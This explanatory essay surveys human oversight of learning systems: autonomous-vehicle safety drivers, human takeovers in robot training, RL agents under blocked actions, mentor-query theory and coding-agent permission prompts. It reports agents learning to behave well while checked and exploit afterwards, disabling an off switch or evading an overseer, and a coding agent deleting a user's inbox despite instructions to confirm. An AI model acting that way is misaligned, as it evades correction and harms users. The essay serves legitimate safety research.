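Many companies still use safety drivers, but a growing share of testing takes place without them. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in California and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the year to November 2025, test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the state, and nearly half of those miles were driverless. The driverless share was 12% a year earlier, according to figures in the California DMV's *Over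 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

Since April 2026, a company has had to test an ordinary-sized vehicle with a driver for 50,000 miles, or a heavy truck for 500,000 miles, before it can get a driverless permit. These distances are short for detecting rare dangers. Even if a car completed 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure, the true rate could be as high as one every 17,000 miles (at 95% confidence).

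Until 2026, California required companies to report every disengagement, including each time the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used these reports to criticise Nuro, a company working with Uber on robotaxis, whose cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but only 646 in 2025. The drop could be due to worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers.

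Disengagement reports also cannot show how often a safety driver misses errors, because a driver who misses one does not take over, and there is no disengagement to report. An operator who was watching television could therefore have few reported disengagements. The NTSB also noted the criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep control in riskier situations.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now dropped the requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they counted routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report system failures that made a test driver take over, and hard braking during tests. The braking data could reveal some dangers that the car caught but the driver missed.

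Crash data are no better for judging safety drivers, because the totals combine cars with and without one. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles to the federal road safety regulator in the 12 months before June 2026. Reports since 2021 include two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries. Consumer Reports has also complained that many companies report far fewer crashes than they should.

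Regulators still treat a safety driver as a remedy when automation fails, and California's new rules allow the DMV to order a company to return one to its cars. The DMV had already required a safety driver when it restored the permit of the Chinese company Pony.ai. In 2021, a software fault had shut down the automation in one of the company's test cars, and the car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. If that failure had happened again, the driver would have had less time to take over than drivers need on average in a simulator.

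## Robots trained with human takeovers

A safety driver's main job is to prevent crashes, but in robotics laboratories the person who takes over from a learning robot also teaches it. The robot practises a task on real hardware, the person steps in when it goes wrong, and the learning algorithm uses the person's movements as training data.

The person usually holds a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the robot's hand in whatever direction they push or twist it. Their commands replace those of the robot's policy until they let go. Typical tasks are plugging a memory card into a motherboard, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

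### Who decides when to switch

The first methods of this kind trained robots purely by imitation. In HG-DAgger, published in 2019, the supervisor decides when to take over, and the robot learns to copy what the supervisor does while in control. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that HG-DAgger does not use information about when the supervisor chose to step in. The robot may therefore learn to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them.

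ThriftyDAgger, which followed in 2022, lets the robot decide when to hand over control. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two gates as novelty and risk. The robot hands over control when its situation is too unlike its training data, or when its chance of finishing the task is too low. Engineers specify only how often the robot should ask for help, and the algorithm works out both thresholds from its data. "Risk" here means the risk of failing at the task, so this gate might not stop a robot that is on course to finish the task but damage something in the process.

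A robot that only imitates also picks up the operator's weaknesses. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) used HG-DAgger to train a robot to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, a task people find fiddly by remote control. The robot improved quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its training data. Their method, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, reached a stable 100%.

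### HIL-SERL: corrections as experience

The best-known system that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning is HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested it on a range of assembly and handling tasks (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier that rewards the robot when it completes the task. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising while the operator watches.

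The software keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for practice. It puts the steps under human control into both stores and the robot's own steps only into the practice store. Each round of training draws equally from the two, so corrections make up a larger share of the training samples than of the running time. The robot learns which actions tend to lead to the reward, so it does not have to copy the corrections and can discover faster actions than the operator's.

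Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. The trained robots succeeded in every evaluation trial and took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average. Robots that had only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt. Some of these tests were small. For example, the trained robots assembled a complete shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

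Luo and colleagues used no takeovers for one task, in which the robot whips a single block out of a Jenga tower. They considered live correction impractical there and gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead.

HIL-SERL did much worse when Zhao and colleagues gave it more room to explore. In earlier experiments, robots had typically moved objects less than 10 cm, but in theirs the robot moved objects up to 30 cm and its hand was free to rotate. Under these conditions, HIL-SERL succeeded in 27% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, and it never hung the knot without help.

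The operator intervenes often at the start of HIL-SERL training and less as the robot improves, but this is still a lot of work over a whole training run. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, found that a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of all steps. Lin and colleagues, an overlapping team with the same model of robot arm, measured 54.0% on a partly different set of tasks. Even for wiping a whiteboard, which both teams tested, the rates were 30.5% and 63.1% respectively. The intervention rate probably depends on the operator's habits and the length of training as well as on the robot, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

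### UniIntervene: noticing that the robot is stuck

Deng and colleagues argue that when robots are trained with human takeovers, most of the human effort goes to robots that are in no danger but are making no progress. Their system, UniIntervene, does much of that work instead.

UniIntervene relies on a value estimate, V, which starts near 0 and should rise to 1 as the robot completes the task. Before online training begins, a network learns to estimate V from recordings of successful and failed attempts. During practice, UniIntervene predicts what the robot's camera will show after the next action and estimates the value of that predicted state.

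A low value alone is a poor reason to intervene, because robots often pass through awkward positions while gripping or aligning an object. UniIntervene therefore looks at the trend over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9<sup>i</sup> × (0.005 − ΔV<sub>i</sub>)

ΔV<sub>i</sub> is the change in value *i* steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress the designers expect per step. R is positive when recent progress has been slower than that and negative when it has been faster. The factor 0.9<sup>i</sup> gives recent steps more weight, and (1 − V) shrinks the signal as the robot nears completion. A network learns to predict R, and UniIntervene takes over when the prediction reaches zero.

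The software then picks a target position for the robot. For each task, it stores 120 to 240 short stretches of earlier attempts in which the robot made clear progress. It finds the stretch whose starting point is most like the present situation and uses the position at the end of that stretch as the target. A recovery policy produces eight corrective movements towards that position. The software adds these to the training data, much as HIL-SERL does with a person's corrections. The operator can still take over if the recovery fails or the robot is about to do something unsafe.

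With UniIntervene, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but each rate comes from only 100 trials, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues also tested a rival system designed to predict failures instead of stagnation. It often missed failures that were hard to see, such as a memory card that was not quite in its slot. On that task its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.33 out of 1. UniIntervene's trigger scored 0.88 on a pair of tasks that included this one. However, the labels used to score it came from rules applied to UniIntervene's own value estimates, so the score measures how well the trigger follows those rules and doesn't show that it intervenes whenever a person would.

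### UniIntervene++: learning when to hand control back

UniIntervene's value estimates and recovery policy do not change during practice, although the robot does. Help that a beginner needs can hold back a robot that is almost competent. UniIntervene++ therefore learns during practice which of three controllers should run the robot:

- the robot's own policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the hand back towards the path of a successful demonstration
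- CodePolicy, a task-specific program that combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and trying again

A scheduler estimates how much reward each controller would bring from the current situation and picks the one with the highest estimate. It subtracts a small penalty for using either form of help, and another for running any controller for a long time. When the chosen controller finishes or runs out of time, the scheduler chooses again, so it decides whether to hand control back in the same way it decides whether to take it.

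A scheduler that has learned to choose the helpers over the robot might never detect that the robot has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly makes the robot work unaided for a short period. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Repeated passes lengthen the next unaided period, and straying or a safety problem shortens it.

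In one task the robot had to pick up a ring and transfer it. As its success rate rose from zero to 88%, its own policy's share of the running time rose from 36% to 91%. The averages over five tasks in each study were:

| Method | Success, June 2026 | Human control, June 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Human control, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
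| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In the October comparison, UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL, though it still needed much less human control. Its intervention rates for whiteboard wiping and tube insertion are identical to the decimal place in both studies. Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier measurements instead of repeating them.

UniIntervene++ cut human control to almost nothing by automating help. Automated helpers or people still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps, slightly more than the operator's share under HIL-SERL. Without CodePolicy, the success rate was zero on the two tasks that Lin and colleagues checked. Part of the labour saving therefore depends on having a suitable program for each task.

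Lin and colleagues rely on a human operator as the final safeguard. The operator, not the scheduler, decides when to take over, and did so mostly early in training, when the robot could still move into unsafe positions.

This makes the operator's job much more like a safety driver's. Training on the ring task took 82,000 steps, or 131 minutes. A person controlled the robot for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, and watched the rest of the time. Under HIL-SERL the operator was busy for much of the session and so had less chance to become inattentive. Neither study measured whether operators stayed alert.

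### Stuck robots and dangerous robots

A person may take over because the robot is stuck or because harm is near, and the two cases require different kinds of reliability. Intervening late on a stuck robot wastes some time. UniIntervene can therefore wait for several steps of poor progress before it acts, and if it misses a stuck robot, the attempt fails and the next one begins. When harm is near, it may be too late to intervene by the time such a trend appears, and a single miss may cause unacceptable harm.

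The warning signs differ too. A robot pressing a card into its slot too hard may be making excellent progress until the card breaks. UniIntervene's signal would be negative throughout and especially weak near the end of the task because of the factor (1 − V).

These experiments mainly measure interventions that help the robot make progress. HIL-SERL's operators stepped in both when the robot got stuck and when it was heading for a position it could not recover from, and the intervention rate combines the two. Human takeovers in UniIntervene++ come closer to measuring safety, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many of them prevented harm or how often the operator was too late. A rate of 0.00% for towel folding could mean that nothing dangerous happened, or that something did and nobody stepped in.

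Reports of damage are just as scarce. Luo and colleagues write that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, and the assembled computer started up. Neither UniIntervene study gives a count of damage or safety violations, nor do Zhao and colleagues. Such events may well have been rare, because much of the protection in these laboratories does not depend on the operator. HIL-SERL's low-level controller limits how hard the robot can push during contact, so even random actions are reasonably safe. Zhao and colleagues confined the robot's hand to a box a few tens of centimetres across. Most of the mistakes people still had to correct were dropped objects and failed insertions, which are not catastrophic.

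### Why the timing of takeovers needed rules

Zhao and colleagues found that the results of training depended heavily on when the operator stepped in. If one method happened to get better-timed help than another, a comparison between them would be unfair. They therefore wrote a standard procedure for the operator:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts, and finish the task each time.
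2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, do not intervene. Let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They admit that people can't follow this strictly, and treat it as a guide.

The reason for holding back is that a robot can come to rely on its helper. Zhao and colleagues report that training became less efficient when the operator corrected every small mistake, though this comes from practical experience rather than a controlled test. Luo and colleagues similarly advise against repeatedly using long takeovers to carry the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. The algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's earlier positions were, because it credits them with a success that the person produced.

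The operator's skill matters as well as the timing. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one who needed 125. HG-DAgger's results varied widely between the two operators. Their method was steadier, at around 74% success late in training. It copies people closely where their actions are consistent and relies more on the reward elsewhere.

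Intervention rules that help a robot learn can be unsafe. Under the second and third rules, the operator lets the robot make the same serious mistake twice before preventing it. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a wasted attempt inside a safe box. An overseer guarding against catastrophic actions has to step in the first time, even if the robot learns more slowly as a result.

### Learning from the interruption itself

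A person who takes over from a robot shows it what to do, and also that they disliked what it was doing. RLIF, a method from 2024, uses only the second signal. It gives the robot a reward of −1 when a person intervenes and 0 otherwise, so the robot learns to avoid interventions. The person's corrections therefore do not have to be good.

Pronovost and colleagues show why this may not be enough. An agent could avoid interventions only by doing the task perfectly if the overseer stopped every action that differed from the best one. But when the overseer stops only one dangerous action, many policies avoid intervention, and most of them may be useless. In one of their simulations, the overseer stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never land.

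An agent therefore learns little about the task from an overseer who blocks only catastrophic actions. The Atari agents avoided this problem because they could also learn from the game's score. Pronovost and colleagues instead start with a policy that already contains some information about the task, usually from imitation, and penalise the robot for deviating far from that policy. Their method, RIFT, did land the spacecraft, but it brought no real improvement when the starting policy contained no information about the task beyond how to avoid interventions.

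Late interventions also mistrain the robot, because the penalty falls on whatever it was doing when the overseer reacted. A simulated spacecraft trained with RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time with no delay, but only 1% of the time with a delay of 32 steps. RIFT's success rate stayed at about 99%. The simulator runs at 50 steps a second, so a 32-step delay is about 0.64 seconds, which is shorter than the Pong overseer's average judgement time.

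With RIFT, the trained policy still landed 95% of the time when the overseer had missed 99% of the steps where there was a reason to intervene. That figure measures how well the finished policy performed and doesn't show that training was safe. In real life, the craft that the overseer failed to stop during training might have crashed. The overseers in all these experiments were programs, not people.

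Even without a penalty, an interruption can change what an agent learns. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues ended the attempt at each intervention and set the penalty to zero. Because an attempt that ended early earned no further reward, the agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by having the algorithm estimate the reward the agent would have earned if the attempt had continued.

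### Which algorithms ignore the blocking

Some algorithms adapt to an overseer, while others behave as if there were none. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies which algorithms fall into each group and illustrates the difference with a small example.

An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it earns 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 or 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with "abort", which carries a 3-point penalty. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose.

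The researchers trained four algorithms. The average rewards below follow from the behaviour each one learned:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
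| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and did the task properly would average 1.8.

Q-learning rates a situation by the best action available in it, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action. When the supervisor aborts, the algorithm attributes the 3-point loss to "abort", the action that took place, rather than to the attempt to exploit, so it never learns that exploiting gets it stopped. Virtual Sarsa doesn't learn this either, because it rates the next situation by the action its own policy would choose there.

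Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually taken. It learns that acting in reality tends to end in an abort, so it stays in simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies test whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They found the policy that behaves well during the check and exploits the flaw afterwards.

Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents with the lowest reward because their misbehaviour is easy to see. In a second test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But ignoring interference was a drawback in a third test, where the agent could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they also ignored this change to their actions.

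An agent that ignores blocking is easier for an overseer to understand because it does not learn to hide. But it is more tiring to guard, because it keeps trying the blocked action and the overseer has to catch every attempt for as long as the agent runs. An agent that adapts may make fewer attempts, but it can also learn to evade the overseer, as the Road Runner agent did.

Designers can partly control this by choosing what the software records. If it stores the action the agent proposed instead of the one taken, Q-learning attributes the interruption to the agent's choice, and the agent learns to avoid interruptions. The Atari experiment did this deliberately by attaching a penalty to each blocked action. HIL-SERL stores the person's action and rates the next situation by the robot's own policy, much as Virtual Sarsa does. In theory, robots trained this way should ignore takeovers in the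 long run, but Zhao and colleagues saw robots come to rely on them.

The theory assumes much more experience than a robot gets in an hour or two. Langlois and Everitt's proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every situation and carry out each of those actions infinitely often. If an overseer blocks every catastrophic action, the agent never carries those actions out, so the second condition isn't met.

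## Learning agents that ask for help before they act

An overseer who blocks actions has to notice danger while the agent is acting. Alternatively, the agent can stop in unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor, a person who shows it what to do. If the agent waits for the mentor's answer, nobody has to react quickly or keep watch through long uneventful stretches. ThriftyDAgger's robots hand over control in a similar way, but its rules for when to do so come with no guarantee against harm. Theorists have worked out when such a guarantee is possible.

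### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, divide learning into T rounds. In each round the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff μ of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product:

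chance of no catastrophe = μ<sub>1</sub> × μ<sub>2</sub> × … × μ<sub>T</sub>

Most learning theorists instead add up payoffs and accept any algorithm whose average loss per round tends to zero. That standard is too lenient here because small risks compound over many rounds, as an overseer's misses do. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total loss, measured as regret (the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's), to tend to zero as T grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero.

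The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns about danger only from the mentor. To reuse the mentor's answers, it assumes local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

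### Why occasional questions can fail

Even with that assumption, the general result is negative. If the fraction of time steps on which an algorithm asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cut it into equal sections. The agent has two actions, and in each section one is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the boundaries, so the safe action can change from section to section, without any pattern, and stay within the limit L. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, and it can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

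Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Although each one carries little risk, the chance of surviving them all is roughly one in 77,000.

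### Asking about puddles

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a simple rule. For example, a delivery robot might stop in front of each puddle. Depth runs from 0 to 1, and the mentor crosses puddles shallower than 0.62 and goes around the rest. The robot asks the mentor what to do if it has never asked about a puddle within 0.05 of the current puddle's depth. Otherwise it copies the answer for the nearest depth it has asked about.

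| Depth | Distance to nearest earlier question | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | – | Asks, and crosses |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | Copies "cross" |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | Asks, and crosses |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | Asks, and goes round |
| 0.66 | 0.06 | Asks, and goes round |
| 0.625 | 0.025 | Copies "cross", wrongly |

The robot soon asks only rarely. If puddle depths are evenly spread, it asks about 7 times in its first 10 puddles, 14 times in its first 100 and 15 times in its first 1,000. It can never ask more than 20 times, because the depths it asks about are always more than 0.05 apart.

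But the robot keeps making the mistake in the last row. It crosses every puddle between 0.62 and 0.63, which is about one puddle in 100. With L at 0.1, each of these crossings adds a risk of up to 0.25% on average. The total risk could reach 2.5% after 1,000 puddles and 22% after 10,000, so a fixed threshold does not stay safe indefinitely.

Halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of questions. It also halves both the number of mistakes and the risk of each, which cuts the total risk to a quarter. A robot that will meet 100 times as many puddles can therefore keep the same total risk by using a threshold one tenth the size and asking ten times as many questions. The share of puddles it asks about falls to a tenth of what it was.

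The positive result of Plaut and colleagues extends this reasoning to richer situations. Their algorithm keeps a weighted collection of policies the mentor might be following, and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks in some rounds at random. In the others it picks a policy, looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes, and asks if that situation is too far away. The proof multiplies two limits:

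regret ≤ number of mistakes × (L × distance threshold)

The number of mistakes stays small enough only if the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class that the agent knows in advance. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations do not cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for rules with a single cut-off, like the puddle rule, but in the negative result it grows with the number of sections.

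### Earning a reward in a world without resets

A robot that avoids catastrophe by standing still is not much use, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must also earn reward in a world where some steps are irreversible. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under some earlier definitions, an agent was judged only on how well it did from the state it had reached, so an agent stuck in the "Hell" of the "Heaven or Hell" problem counted as a success.

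The proof has three steps:

1. An algorithm that learns well when it sees the right answer in every round still learns when it sees the answer only in a random sample of rounds.
2. Adding questions in unfamiliar situations turns it into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every payoff function the assumptions allow also earns nearly as much as the mentor, because it rarely strays into situations much worse than those the mentor would reach. The shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the total regret about catastrophe.

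The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the fraction of the time it asks for help tends to zero. This guarantee allows for infinitely many situations. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

The guarantee becomes very weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers and a run of length T, the bound on how often the agent asks for help falls roughly as T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>. Halving the bound takes a run 16 times as long if n is 1, and about 4 million times as long if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it needn't ask questions across the whole space of situations.

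### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier reached a related guarantee without using a measure of similarity. Their agent considers a very large set of world-models, each a rule for predicting what follows from its actions, and updates their probabilities as it observes. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, and picks the plan with the highest score. A novel plan is likely to score low because it is likely to look bad under at least one model.

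The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more than the agent's worst-case estimate, or when every plan is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero.

For any event that has never happened, the probability that the agent will be the first to cause it is at most:

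(1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event happens. Until then the two worlds produce identical observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent still considers the world where reward stops. Any plan that causes the event is worth nothing in that world, so the agent chooses another plan or asks for help.

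Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. For example, a mentor who always avoids a certain bridge when driving protects the agent from the bridge's collapse, even without knowing that the bridge is weak. An overseer who steps in only to block dangerous actions might let the agent drive onto it.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's models include the real world and the mentor would not cause the event. The agent must also be extremely pessimistic to guard against disasters it initially considers improbable. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long such an agent would keep asking, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models.

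### Which assumptions hold outside the theory

The theory of mentor queries depends on four conditions, and they hold to different degrees in different settings:

| Condition | Video game | Road vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world waits for an answer | Yes, if it can pause | No, unless the car is already safely stopped | Usually |
| The mentor answers correctly | Usually, if the danger is simple | Less reliably, under time pressure | Depends on what the person can see |
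| Similar situations are alike in danger | In Pong, largely | Often not | Often not |
| The agent recognises novelty | Not reliably | Not reliably | Not reliably |

Both papers by Plaut's group suggest a backup driver as a possible mentor. But in their models the mentor answers before the situation changes. Drivers in simulators took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, and a car at 130 km/h covers almost 100 metres in that time. The car would have to predict its own uncertainty or stop safely before asking, and the theory doesn't provide a way to do either. A software agent can wait for an answer before it deletes a file, but waiting is harder for an agent that is bidding in an auction or fending off a cyberattack.

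The guarantees also depend on how reliable the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Bainbridge gave similar advice about industrial processes. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work also follows a fixed rule, whereas a tired person may give different answers to the same question. If the mentor mistakenly said "cross" at a depth of 0.90, the puddle robot could go on to cross puddles between 0.85 and 0.95 without asking again. The full algorithm's random questions would give it some chance to correct the error.

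Similarity is hard to measure in a way that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that placed the two far apart. Software has many such jumps. In *DelegationBench*, a set of tests of when software agents should ask, Pochampally (2026) contrasts moving a file to the Trash, which the user can undo for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. The two commands may differ by a single setting.

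### Experiments on when agents ask

Recognising novelty is also difficult in principle. In general, no detector can avoid all errors when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, although some further assumptions make the problem easier (*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025)).

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in CoinRun, a game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor.

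Over 1,000 test runs, asking for help improved the results even when the agent asked rarely. But agents that asked when they were unsure which action to take mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual image. An agent that asks too late in this game only misses a coin, but asking for help after an irreversible action is useless.

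To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-requesting policies directly on the test levels. One received the screen as input, and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, and asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). Apparently the agent had never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough. A detector that relies on such a representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

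In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used 19 simulated environments to test 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy. The experts were programs, so the experiment did not measure how well people would have responded.

Software agents built on language models often fail to stop even when they have the relevant information. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records conflict. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. In one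 task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Agents were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

The agents in these tests do not learn from the answers, so the results are evidence only about whether an agent knows when to ask. Pochampally found that ten models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action could not be undone, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. But every model asked less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool version also did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

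The answer can also be ambiguous. When the user replied with a plain "yes", the agents went ahead after 97.5% of simple requests for permission but only a third of questions about timing. In the theory, the mentor always replies with an action, which avoids this ambiguity.

When Pochampally gave the models written rules about when to ask, three of them made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Clear rules are therefore a good safeguard against dangers that designers can list in advance. For other dangers, the agent still has to recognise for itself that it should ask.

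## Approving a coding agent's commands: people against a classifier

An agent does not have to recognise danger itself if the software around it requires a person's approval before every risky step. Coding agents are programs, built on language models, that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them can work this way. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows the developer a proposed command in a permission prompt and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it.

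The agent waits for approval, so attention, rather than reaction time, limits the overseer. The studies below do not involve agents that learn from being blocked, so they are evidence only about overseers and classifiers.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

A developer may face hundreds of permission requests a day, almost all for harmless commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Of the 107 software practitioners they also surveyed, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they took more care when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys.

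This loss of attention through repeated approval is called approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

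Careful people may still approve almost every command. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them. But even a careful reader can fail if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

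*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They now monitor the agent instead of approving its commands, so reaction time matters again. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

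### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an intervention classifier decides instead of the person.

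The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
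| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

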